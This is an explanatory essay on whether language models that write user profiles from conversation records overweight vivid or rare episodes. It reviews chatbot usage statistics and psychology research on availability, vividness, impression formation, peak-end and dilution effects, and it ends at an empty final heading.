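# Vividness and salience bias in how language models weigh evidence about people

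## What does it mean to overweight a vivid episode in someone's history?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Some assistants now write a short description of each user from past conversations and use it in later ones. Models also summarize interviews, case notes and activity logs about people who may never have used an assistant. In all of these tasks, the model has to determine how much weight to give each event relative to the rest. Psychologists have long asked whether people give striking events too much weight when they judge someone, and the same question arises for language models.

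The *record* is all the information a model has about a person. An *episode* is one event or conversation in the record, and a *profile* is the short description the model writes from the record.

Take an invented user whose record holds 200 conversations with an assistant. In 110 of them the user asks about spreadsheets and email, in 50 about cooking and in 36 about home repairs. Three concern a quarrel with a sister. In one conversation the user asks whether life has meaning. Here is a profile of this user in 32 words:

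> This user mostly asks the assistant to fix spreadsheets and draft email for office work. They often ask how to cook particular dishes, and they also ask how to make home repairs.

And here is another, also in 32 words:

> This user has asked whether life has meaning and discussed a quarrel with their sister. They ask for help with spreadsheets and email, and also ask about cooking and home repairs.

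Every sentence in both profiles is true. The second covers more of the record, since it mentions all five topics and the first leaves out two. But a stranger who read only the second would probably picture a troubled or searching person who also uses spreadsheets, and 196 of the 200 conversations don't support that picture.

### How a true profile can mislead

Researchers who study automatic summaries often check them for *faithfulness*, meaning that the source supports each statement in the summary. Both profiles pass, but checking each statement separately misses the problem with the second profile, which is how much space it gives to one topic. "Has asked whether life has meaning" is true of someone who asked once and of someone who asks every evening. The sentence doesn't say how often the person asked, so readers guess. They reasonably assume that a writer with room for 32 words used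 them for what is typical or important, so a topic that opens the profile and fills a quarter of it seems like a large part of the person's life.

The reader has lost track of the *base rate*, which is how often something happens in the whole record. The base rate is 55% (110 in 200) for spreadsheets and email and 0.5% (1 in 200) for the meaning of life.

Two properties of information might push a model towards the second profile. Information is *vivid* when it is emotionally gripping, concrete or easy to picture. Its *salience* is how much it stands out from what surrounds it, for instance because it is unusual. The two often go together, as they do in the conversation about meaning, but not always. If someone had 199 conversations about grief and asked a single question about import duties, that question would be salient but dull, and any of the conversations about grief would be vivid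 without standing out.

### The representation ratio

The *representation ratio* of a type of episode is its share of the profile divided by its share of the record. It measures how far the profile departs from the record's proportions. A ratio of 1 means that the two shares are equal, and a ratio of 0 means that the profile leaves that type of episode out. In the second profile, 8 of the 32 words (25%) concern the meaning of life, which makes up 0.5% of the record, so the ratio is 0.25/0.005 = 50.

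| Topic | Share of record | Share of first profile | Ratio | Share of second profile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets and email | 55% | 50% | 0.91 | 25% | 0.45 |
| Cooking and home repairs | 43% | 50% | 1.16 | 25% | 0.58 |
| Quarrel with sister | 1.5% | 0% | 0 | 25% | 16.7 |
| Meaning of life | 0.5% | 0% | 0 | 25% | 50 |

The ratio depends on what one counts. If the conversation about meaning was long and held 5% of all the words in the record, its ratio by words would be 5 instead of 50. Any mention of something rare also gets a high ratio in a short profile. A single word in a 32-word profile is about 3% of the text, six times the conversation's share of the record. The eight-word sentence about meaning would have a ratio of 1 only in a 1,600-word profile. Anyone writing a profile of ordinary length therefore has to either leave a rare episode out or overrepresent it.

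The ratio also doesn't measure how a sentence will affect a reader. Suppose the second profile began, "This user has asked once, in two hundred conversations, whether life has meaning." The reader would now know the base rate and be much less likely to be misled. But the ratio would rise from 50 to about 70, because the longer sentence takes up 13 of the profile's 37 words.

A high ratio is therefore not necessarily an error, because some rare facts deserve the space. If one of the 50 cooking conversations had mentioned a severe peanut allergy, an eight-word sentence about it would also have a ratio of 50 and might be the most useful sentence in the profile. How much an episode should count depends on what it reveals about the person and what the profile is for. Overweighting a vivid episode means giving it, because it is vivid, more influence than those considerations and its frequency justify.

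### Where the distortion can enter

A profile may become skewed when episodes are selected, before any writing begins. A model given 200 conversations will not mention them all, and an assistant's memory may keep only a handful. Vivid episodes could be selected more often than dull ones, but a skew can also arise with no preference for vividness. A system that kept one example of each topic would hold five episodes from the invented record, including the conversation about meaning. If each episode then got equal space in the profile, the ratio for that conversation would be 40.

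The model can also distort a profile through the weight it gives a selected episode, which depends on how many words the episode gets, where they appear and how strong they are. The representation ratio measures only the number of words. If the sentence about meaning moved from the beginning of the second profile to the end, the ratio would stay at 50, but the profile would probably leave a different impression.

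The remaining danger is that a model treats one episode as a description of what the person is like. Psychologists distinguish a *state*, which is how someone feels or acts at one time, from a *trait*, which is a lasting disposition. "This user has asked whether life has meaning" reports something that happened. "This user is searching for meaning in life" describes a continuing condition, though it is also eight words long and has the same ratio of 50. Even changing "has asked" to "asks" is enough to make one conversation sound like a pattern, because English uses the simple present for habits. A strict check for faithfulness should reject the claim about searching, since one conversation cannot establish it, but a lenient check might accept it because the record does contain a conversation on the subject.

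Keeping these separate helps because a model could do well at one and badly at another. For example, it might choose representative episodes, give each a fair amount of space, and still describe someone's behavior during a bad week as a personality trait.

### A test that would isolate the bias

If a model wrote the second profile, that alone would not show that vividness was the cause. The conversation about meaning is both the most gripping in the record and the rarest, so a model would produce the same text whether it favoured vivid material, favoured unusual material or simply mentioned every topic.

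To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to vary vividness and frequency independently. One way is to write vivid and plain versions of conversations about a topic, with the same facts in both, and put each version into two records of 200 conversations, one with 2 conversations on the topic and the other with 100. The two versions must have the same length, because the model may give more space to longer text. They must also occupy the same positions in the record, because an effect of recency could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of vividness. The experimenter then asks for a profile of fixed length, measures the topic's share of it, and repeats the exercise with many topics and records.

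The table below gives invented results for three kinds of model, with four topics in every record.

| Version of the topic | Share of record | Profile share if space follows frequency | Profile share if every topic gets equal space | Profile share if vividness adds space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid, rare | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Plain, rare | 1% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Vivid, frequent | 50% | 50% | 25% | 70% |
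| Plain, frequent | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The last two models look the same in the first row, where both give the vivid, rare topic a quarter of the profile. Distinguishing them requires comparing vivid and plain topics at the same frequency. The wording makes a difference only in the last column.

Keeping the facts equal would be hard in practice, because vivid wording tends to add information. "She threw a plate at the wall" is more gripping than "we argued", but it also describes a worse quarrel, so a model that gave it more room might be right to do so. A fairer comparison would be between "she threw a plate at the wall" and the same event with blue shards skidding across the kitchen floor, since the plate's colour is no further evidence about the sister.

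### How rare emotional conversations are

Four of the 200 invented conversations, or 2%, concern a relationship or a question about life, which is close to the share researchers have measured. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, used a language model to sort ChatGPT messages by topic. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages, and games and role-play made up 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Computer programming made up 4.2%.

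OpenAI now regularly publishes usage data for its chatbot, ChatGPT, sorted with the same instructions. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), the marketing journalist Luis Rijo reviewed the data, which cover a million messages a month from adults. In September 2026, practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and fitness questions, made up 28.1% of messages. Writing made up 21.4%, images and other media 8.8%, and technical help 4.6%. Work accounted for 32.2%, so the invented user, with 55% on spreadsheets and email, is more work-focused than average. The data cover only individual accounts and omit OpenAI's coding agent, and according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), they probably underrepresent business and technical use. Adding that use would presumably make the emotional share even smaller.

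Other counts are higher, largely because they measure different things. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has published two. The earlier one covered what Anthropic calls affective conversations, in which people turn to Claude out of emotional or psychological need, for example for counselling, companionship or advice about other people. ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support* reports that these made up 2.9% of 4.5 million conversations, with companionship and role-play below 0.5%. In 2026 Anthropic sampled a million conversations, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and looked for people seeking personal guidance. According to the University of Michigan, people sought it in about 6% of the conversations, but mostly about health, careers or money. Relationships made up 12% of that 6%, or about 0.7% of all the conversations.

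Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 American adults chose to share between July 2025 and June 2026. Its classifier labeled 22% of them as concerning health in a broad sense and a fifth of those as about emotional support, which works out to about 4.4% of all the conversations.

The highest recent figure comes from an internal OpenAI document. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) reports that the document puts life advice at 15% of ChatGPT conversations, with nearly half of these about relationships, which would be about 7% of the total. According to Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026), an employee gave the document to the New York Times and OpenAI has not published the number, so its definitions are hard to check. Part of the gap with the 1.9% figure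 probably comes from counting whole conversations instead of single messages. Some may come from a broader definition of advice, since a request to polish a dating profile could count as writing in one scheme and as relationship advice in another.

The choice of sample also matters. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) classed 16.73% of the Australian conversations it took from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, as self-expression. That category includes small talk and role-play as well as personal reflection. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate paper on India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that self-reflection was a distinctive personal use in Brazil but not in the other three countries.

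Some of these counts also depend on summaries. For the experiment in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), one OpenAI model condensed each conversation to one sentence, and a smaller model assigned that sentence to one of 15 topics. If the first model tended to keep the most striking part of a mixed conversation, the count of emotional conversations would be too high.

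None of these averages is the base rate for a particular person. If 2% of conversations are emotional, the pattern is closer to a few people having many and most having none than to everyone having one now and then. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found no signs of emotional engagement in the vast majority of the ChatGPT conversations they examined, and even among heavy users only a small group showed a high degree of it. A conversation about the meaning of life may be unusual in one person's record and the fortieth of its kind in another's, and a model can tell which only by counting similar conversations in the record it has.

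## Does vivid evidence sway people more than dull evidence?

People seldom have a count to consult when they judge how often something happens, so they rely on memory. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often use a shortcut called the *availability heuristic*, in which they judge something to be common if examples of it come to mind easily. This usually works, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It goes wrong when examples are easy to remember for some other reason, such as being dramatic.

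Tversky and Kahneman imagined a clinician whose patient says he is tired of life. The clinician wonders whether the patient will attempt suicide and thinks back to earlier patients. He mostly recalls those who attempted suicide, because they are more memorable than depressed patients who did not. If nearly all of those who attempted suicide were severely depressed, the clinician may conclude that a severely depressed patient is likely to attempt suicide, although only a minority of depressed patients do.

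### Letters and famous names

Tversky and Kahneman's experiments used much less emotional material. In one, 152 people judged whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of English words or as the third. All five are more common in third place. But words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, and 105 participants chose the first position for most of the letters. The median estimate was that each letter was twice as common in first place as in third.

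The choice of letters weakens this result. Tversky and Kahneman chose all five from the only eight consonants that appear more often in third place than in first. Someone who assumed, without trying to recall any words, that consonants tend to come at the beginning would get all five wrong, even though the assumption is right for most consonants.

Their experiment with famous names is more convincing, because it measured memory as well as judgment. Participants heard a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. Some recordings had 19 famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men. Others had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Some participants wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 people judged whether the recording had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with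 the famous names.

With 19 names against 20, though, even a slight bias could change the answer. Another of their experiments gives a better idea of the bias's size. Participants heard pairs of personality traits between one and four times each, then judged how often each pair had occurred. They gave higher estimates for pairs that go together naturally, such as selfish and greedy, than for unrelated pairs, such as humble and messy. But the difference was slight, and Tversky and Kahneman described the judgments as generally accurate.

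### Judging causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, came closer to testing vividness itself than studies of fame or natural association did. They asked people in the United States how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They expected people to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes such as homicide and to underestimate deaths from "quiet killers".

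Participants generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also seemed to exaggerate sensational causes. They judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many people. The newspapers that Lichtenstein and colleagues examined had a similar skew, reporting homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common.

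These findings became a standard illustration of the availability heuristic. But Pachur (2024) pointed out in *The perception of dramatic risks* that nobody had tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes of death differently. Pachur classified 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, and compared each cause's rank in people's estimates with its rank in the death statistics. He did this for the original data and for two later studies that used the same list, one German and one Swiss.

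The media overrepresented dramatic causes of death in all three datasets, but people overestimated them only in the original American one. Across all three, the data were between five and seven times more probable if drama made no difference to people's estimates than if it did. The number of cases people could remember from their own social circles predicted their estimates much better. Availability may therefore still affect the estimates, but people seem to discount deaths they know about only from the news.

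Pachur's method would miss any error that leaves the order of the causes unchanged, and the three studies had only 204 participants in total. However, most of the evidence still went against the bias after he added eight datasets that recorded people's estimates but not media coverage.

### How recall feels and what people recall

The experiment with famous names doesn't settle how the availability heuristic works. Participants may have based their answers on the names they recalled, which were mostly famous, or they may have noticed that the famous names came easily and treated that feeling of ease as information. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, found a way to test these two explanations against each other.

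In one study, German students described either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, then rated how assertive they were. Most people can think of 6 examples easily but struggle to reach 12. The students who described 12 should therefore rate themselves as more assertive if they judge by what they recall, but less assertive if they judge by how easily the examples came.

In the first experiment, students who described 6 assertive occasions rated themselves at 6.3 out of 10 on average, and those who described 12 rated themselves at 5.2. Students who described *unassertive* occasions showed the opposite pattern, averaging 5.2 after 6 examples and 6.2 after 12. The experiment had only 40 participants, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a second experiment with 158 students reproduced it.

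In the third experiment, 78 students did the task while listening to meditation music. The researchers told some that the music helped people remember times they had been assertive, and others that it helped people remember times they had been unassertive. Some students could therefore attribute the ease or difficulty of the task to the music. The table gives the students' average ratings of their own assertiveness on a nine-point scale.

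| Occasions described | Could the music explain how recall felt? | Rating after 6 examples | Rating after 12 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | No | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Assertive | Yes | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Unassertive | No | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Unassertive | Yes | 5.1 | 4.0 |

Students who had described more assertive occasions again rated themselves as less assertive when the music could not explain the feeling, but as more assertive when it could. In the second case, they seem to have ignored the feeling and relied on the examples themselves.

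Many researchers adopted this design. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, statistically pooled the results of 263 studies in a *meta-analysis*. In studies that kept to the original design, the average effect was a correlation of 0.25. Journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones, and correcting for this *publication bias* reduced the figure to between 0.16 and 0.19. The feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of the effect, so something else must contribute. For example, people who have to find 12 examples may also think of more counterexamples.

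Direct attempts to repeat the assertiveness experiment have been less successful than that average suggests. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), one project repeated 12 experiments in a large, nationally representative sample, and the assertiveness experiment was the only one that failed to replicate. Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021), in *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*, could not reproduce it with 661 participants either, and in their three eyewitness studies, ease of recall had no effect on witnesses' confidence. In three of the four studies, the task designed to be harder did feel harder to participants, but this didn't change their judgments. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, found no direct effect in two preregistered experiments with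 392 participants.

All this casts doubt on the idea that the feeling of ease influences judgment, but not on the simpler idea that people judge by what they remember and remember some things better than others.

### The vividness hypothesis

The availability heuristic is mainly about frequency. In *Human Inference* (1980), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross claimed more broadly that vivid information influences people's judgments more than dull information that is equally good or better evidence. They also counted information as vivid if it was close to the person in time or space. They expected people to pay more attention to vivid information, think about it more and remember it better.

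In *The Differential Impact of Abstract vs. Concrete Information on Decisions* (1977), Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett studied how psychology students choose courses. Some students saw average ratings from everyone who had taken each course, while others heard a few students talk about the courses in person. The personal comments had much more influence on which courses students said they would take, even though the averages summarized the experience of far more people.

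Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Nisbett (1980), in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias*, studied how people generalize from one case. Participants read a colorful account of a woman who had been on welfare for many years, and afterward viewed welfare recipients in general less favorably. It made little difference whether the researchers had said that her long stay was typical or that most recipients left much sooner. In a second experiment, participants watched an interview with a prison guard who seemed either humane or cruel. Their opinion of prison guards in general shifted to match, even when they knew this guard was unusual.

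Neither set of experiments isolates vividness. A student who describes a course in person gives reasons for liking it, which an average rating lacks, and may also seem more trustworthy. Hamill and her colleagues showed that people generalize too readily from a single case but did not compare a vivid version of it with a dull one, so a dry summary of the woman's history might have had the same effect.

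### Looking for the effect

Other researchers had compared vivid and dull versions of the same message, using concrete or abstract language, pictures or no pictures, and video or print. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson (1982) reviewed these experiments in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* and found that most showed no difference. They concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". The main exception was that case histories often had more influence than statistics, but people may neglect statistics because they find them hard to use rather than dull.

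In *The Vividness Effect* (1988), Rebecca Collins and colleagues, including Taylor and Thompson, offered an explanation for why so many people believe in an effect that appears so weak. In two experiments, participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes more than the dull ones did. People may assume that a gripping message is also convincing.

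Vividness can even weaken a message. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly (1993), in *Vividness Can Undermine the Persuasiveness of Messages*, played recorded editorials to 171 students. Those who heard a vivid version agreed with it less than those who heard a dull one, by 0.46 standard deviations, a moderate difference by the usual conventions in psychology. Frey and Eagly argued that the vivid details distracted listeners from the argument.

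Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, tried to explain why vividness sometimes makes a message more persuasive, sometimes makes it less so, and often has no effect. They proposed that vivid material makes people think more about a message, which brings to mind other things they know. The message becomes more persuasive if those thoughts are favorable and less persuasive if they are unfavorable, while a mixture leaves attitudes roughly unchanged. For example, a vivid description of a restaurant kitchen might put off a reader who once got food poisoning and attract one who loves to cook.

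### Competition for attention

In most of the experiments Taylor and Thompson reviewed, each participant received either the vivid message or the dull one. Someone given a single message in a laboratory will probably read it even if it is dull, so vividness has little chance to make a difference. Taylor and Thompson contrasted these experiments with research on salience, which had produced more reliable effects. Something salient draws attention away from other things present at the same time.

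In *Point of View and Perceptions of Causality*, Taylor and Susan Fiske (1975) seated observers around two people having a conversation, so that everyone heard the same words and only their view differed. Observers who faced one speaker thought that this person had done more to steer the conversation than the other. Observers who could see both equally well thought that the two had been about equally influential.

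Memory works in a similar way. In *Bizarre Imagery as an Effective Memory Aid*, McDaniel and Einstein asked people to form bizarre and ordinary mental images. A dog riding a bicycle would be bizarre, and a dog chasing one would be ordinary. People remembered the bizarre images better when a list mixed the two kinds, but they remembered both about equally well when each list contained only one kind.

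In *Judgmental Biases Resulting from Differing Availabilities of Arguments* (1980), Robert Reyes, William Thompson and Gordon Bower had mock jurors read about a drunk-driving case in which one side's arguments were vivid and the other's were dull. The jurors' immediate verdicts hardly depended on which side was vivid, but two days later their opinions had moved towards the vivid side. This shift would be expected if the jurors forgot the dull arguments sooner.

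Jonathan Shedler and Melvin Manis tested that explanation in *Can the Availability Heuristic Explain Vividness Effects?* (1986). Their participants read arguments for and against a mother's fitness to raise her child, and one side's arguments contained colorful but irrelevant details. Participants remembered those arguments better and leaned towards that side. But a statistical analysis found no link between the two effects, so better memory did not appear to have changed their judgments.

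These two studies come closest to the problem of judging a person from a long history, because each reader saw both vivid and dull evidence. They also nearly held the facts constant, since the extra details added vividness but no evidence. But the participants read short cases with balanced arguments, and neither study varied how often a kind of event had occurred.

### Pooled results on vividness

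The largest body of later evidence concerns persuasion. In *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, Blondé and Girandola (2016) pooled 43 experiments, mostly on advertisements or health messages, with 7,575 participants in total. Vivid messages influenced attitudes more than dull ones did, by 0.31 standard deviations (*d* = 0.31), and also had more influence on stated intentions (*d* = 0.39).

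A d of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the vivid message would have a more favorable attitude than a randomly chosen person who saw the dull one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect. When Blondé and Girandola removed the experiments with extreme results, the advantage fell to 0.17 for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. With a d of 0.17, the 59% becomes 55%.

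Even these figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola left out studies that reported a nonsignificant result without giving the averages, and such studies probably found small effects. Their plots also showed the lopsided pattern that publication bias produces. They considered this bias unlikely because a statistical test for it was not significant, though the results were close to significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions). Only one of the 43 experiments dates from before 1982, so the meta-analysis does not overturn Taylor and Thompson's reading of the earlier work.

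Results also varied widely around the average. For attitudes, single experiments ranged from a disadvantage of 0.46 to an advantage of 1.82. Vividness had larger effects in experiments where people remembered more of the message, and in those where they had more positive thoughts about it. The second pattern fits Kisielius and Sternthal's account, but it rests on just six experiments. Vividness also changed attitudes more when the topic was pleasant, such as a product for sale, than when it was unpleasant, such as a disease. This runs against the expectation that distressing material has the most power. The results did not support another popular idea, that vivid details help only when they reinforce the main argument.

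Even if vivid evidence persuades people more, they may not be overweighting it. An attractive photograph in an advertisement may make people want a product more, but there is no correct amount to want it. Showing that people overweight vivid evidence requires a standard, such as a known frequency or a set of facts that stays the same while the wording changes.

### Stories against statistics

Comparisons between anecdotes and statistics come closer to having such a standard, because a statistic based on thousands of people is usually better evidence about a group than a story about one person. Simon Zebregs and colleagues (2015), in *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention*, pooled experiments on health messages. Statistics influenced people's beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, but stories had more influence on their intentions.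 Blondé and Girandola similarly found that vividness had larger effects on intentions when the vivid message was a personal testimonial, although only five of their experiments both used a testimonial and measured intentions.

In their meta-analysis *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, Traci Freling and colleagues (2020) found that anecdotes had more influence than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because a threat was severe, the issue concerned health or the decision affected them personally. Statistics had more influence when people were less engaged. A friend's story would therefore be more likely to sway someone choosing a treatment for their own illness than someone choosing a printer.

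These comparisons have the same limitation as the experiment on course choice. A story differs from a statistic in vividness, form and the number of people it describes. It may also contain information that the statistic lacks, such as what a side effect feels like or how someone coped with it, so people who give weight to the story are not necessarily making a mistake.

### Which claims are well supported

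The best-supported claim is that people notice and remember what stands out from its surroundings. In some experiments, this also changes their judgments. There is also good evidence that a single case can shift people's views of a whole group, even when they know the case is unusual, but this may have little to do with how vivid it is.

The evidence that vivid wording gives the same facts more weight is weaker. Vivid wording probably makes a message slightly more persuasive on average, but it can also make it less persuasive. Two famous findings have even less support. People do not consistently overestimate dramatic causes of death, and the feeling of ease did not change judgments in several large experiments.

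People also track frequency better than the classic demonstrations might suggest. But those demonstrations used lists of names or word pairs that participants heard in a few minutes, so they cannot show how accurately someone would judge frequency after reading hundreds of pages about another person's life.

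## How much should one unusual episode count in judging a person?

*Impression formation* is the way people combine what they know about a person into one judgment. Psychologists who study it have shown many times that acts that are bad, extreme or out of character count for more than ordinary ones. It is harder to say whether such acts count for too much.

### Negative and extreme acts

In *Attention and weight in person perception* (1980), Susan Fiske asked 126 students to judge 16 people from examples of their behavior. She expected negative and extreme acts to carry more weight because they are rarer and therefore more informative. The students did give these acts more weight, and they also spent longer looking at them. Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) later wrote that researchers had repeatedly confirmed that bad information affects impressions of people more than good information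 does.

There are several explanations for why people give bad behavior more weight than good behavior when they judge someone. *Negativity and descriptive extremity in impression formation* (1980) proposed that negative traits carry more weight because they describe more extreme behavior and convey more definite information. John Skowronski and Donal Carlston (1989), in *Negativity and Extremity Biases in Impression Formation*, reviewed the competing accounts and favored one based on *diagnosticity*, which is how well evidence distinguishes between hypotheses about a person. Most honest people never steal, but thieves behave honestly for most of the day, so a theft is strong evidence of dishonesty while paying for groceries is very weak evidence of honesty. The asymmetry reverses for ability. A strong chess player sometimes blunders, but a weak one almost never plays a brilliant game, so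 the brilliant game should count for more than the blunder. If this account is right, people who give a theft extra weight may be reasoning well.

Another explanation is that people tend to avoid those they dislike, so they rarely see anything that would correct a bad first impression (Denrell, 2005, *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*). Someone reading a complete record doesn't have this problem, because the record includes the later conversations whatever the reader thinks of the earlier ones.

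In *From Individual to Group Impressions* (1978), Myron Rothbart and colleagues had participants read about 50 members of a group, 10 of whom had committed crimes. The crimes were minor in one version and serious in the other. Participants who read about serious crimes later gave higher estimates of how many members were criminals, although the number was 10 in both versions. A textbook guide from the publisher Zanichelli (2016) cites this work as showing that distinctive members disproportionately affect group stereotypes. The experiment is unusually relevant here because it varied how extreme the acts were while keeping their frequency constant. But the acts came from 50 people, and a reader may combine the acts of one person differently.

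### Remembering and predicting one person's behavior

Unusual events also come to mind easily, which matters if people judge by what they remember. Carey Morewedge, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested this in *The least likely of times* (2005). PsyBlog's *See How Easily You Can Avoid The Memory Bias* describes one of their studies, in which people recalled one time they had missed a train, the worst time, or three different times. Across the three studies, people who could choose any example recalled events as atypical as those recalled by people asked for an atypical one. Only the people with a free choice then made extreme predictions about how they would feel. According to the British Psychological Society, people who knew their example was extreme seem to have allowed for it.

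*The Least Likely Act* (Morewedge and Todorov, 2012) tested people's predictions about a stranger. In the first experiment, 22 people learned that someone had chosen an animal-themed household item over three equally attractive ordinary ones. They then estimated how likely this person was to choose the animal-themed item from four other sets, in which it was less attractive than the alternatives. Their average estimate was 55.8%, but people who had made the same initial choice themselves chose the animal-themed item only 17.3% of the time. This is a large error, but part of it might come from a general tendency to overestimate unlikely choices, because the experiment had no comparison group that made predictions without seeing the initial choice.

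The next experiment had such a comparison group. Participants watched a woman choose an unusual pink pen and three ordinary ones in blue, black and silver. They then predicted her choice from a new set that had one ordinary pen in each color. If they had given her four choices equal weight, 25% would have predicted pink, but 58.5% did. However, 41.7% of the comparison group, who saw none of her choices, also predicted pink. Seeing the choices therefore accounts for only about half of the excess over 25%.

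It is also unclear whether 58.5% is too high. Most people will happily take a black pen, so choosing one reveals little about someone's tastes. But a person who takes a pink pen when most people wouldn't may really like pink.

Two further experiments tested the role of memory. When participants saw all four choices at once, they later recognized the pink one 87.5% of the time and the others 41.7% of the time. When they saw the choices one by one, which forced them to pay attention to each, the figures were 89.3% and 72.6%. A separate group's predictions followed the same pattern, with 78.3% predicting pink after seeing the choices together and 57.4% after seeing them one by one.

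In the last experiment, some participants saw one woman make all four choices, and others saw four women make one choice each. For the individual, 64.3% of participants predicted pink, compared with 25% for a member of the group. Morewedge and Todorov concluded that people form a single coherent impression of an individual and let the odd choice influence it too much. They suggested that clinicians and admissions committees might predict better by considering what a large group of similar people would do.

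### Peaks and endings

People also seem to judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one, a pattern called the *peak-end rule*. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. On another trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to about 15 °C. The longer trial included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more, and most students knew it had lasted longer, but 22 of the 32 chose to repeat it.

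An earlier experiment by Carol Varey and Kahneman is closer to judging a person from a record. Participants read a series of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes, and judged how bad the whole episode had been. The peak and final ratings together accounted for 94% of the variation in their judgments, and the length of the episode added only 3%. Participants judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. Adding the 4 barely changes the average of all the ratings, from 5 to 4.75, but it lowers the average of the peak and final ratings from 8 to 6.

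*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled 174 results and found that the peak and end of an experience correlated at 0.58 with people's later evaluations of it. But the average of all the moments predicted evaluations about equally well. An experience with a very bad worst moment usually has a bad average too, so a high correlation with the peak doesn't show that people overweight it. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (Mah and Bernstein, 2019) did not find a peak-end effect in three experiments with 988 people.

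Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, surveyed 1,889 people in Germany and Poland four or five times a day for four weeks about how happy they were. At the end, participants rated how happy they were in general. The average of their earlier answers explained 45.7% of the variation in these ratings, and adding each person's happiest and last moments raised this to only 48.1%.

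The wording of the question also mattered. For participants asked to estimate their average answer over the four weeks, their single happiest and last moments had no detectable effect, although their happiest day still did. People generally remembered more anxiety than they had reported at the time, by 1.20 standard deviations when they rated the past four weeks and by 0.67 when they estimated their average answer. People can therefore summarize weeks of experience fairly well, and they do it better when asked for an average.

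### When irrelevant detail weakens telling evidence

People can give too much weight to a striking episode, but they can also give too little to telling evidence. In *The Dilution Effect*, Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley (1981) asked social work students to judge how likely various men were to be child abusers. A fact the students considered telling, such as a drinking problem, influenced them less when it came with irrelevant facts, such as that the man managed a hardware store. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports that irrelevant information also affects judgments of moral character.

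Researchers disagree about what causes the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details about a person weaken people's predictions. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to a norm of everyday conversation: people usually mention things because they matter, so listeners look for meaning even in irrelevant details. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argued instead that the extra details made the person seem less typical of the category. In their experiments, details that fitted the category could strengthen a prediction even though they had no predictive value.

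*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* questions whether people combine evidence badly. Its experiments used simple perceptual stimuli with known correct answers. Adam Sanborn and colleagues developed this line of work in *A Dilution Effect Without Dilution* (2020), where participants judged a mixture of telling and irrelevant evidence fairly accurately but overestimated the telling evidence when they saw it alone.

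In a record of 200 mostly routine conversations, the routine material could dilute a telling episode, leading a reader to give it too little weight. The psychology of judging people therefore doesn't predict that the reader will always err in the same direction.

### Calculating the weight of one conversation

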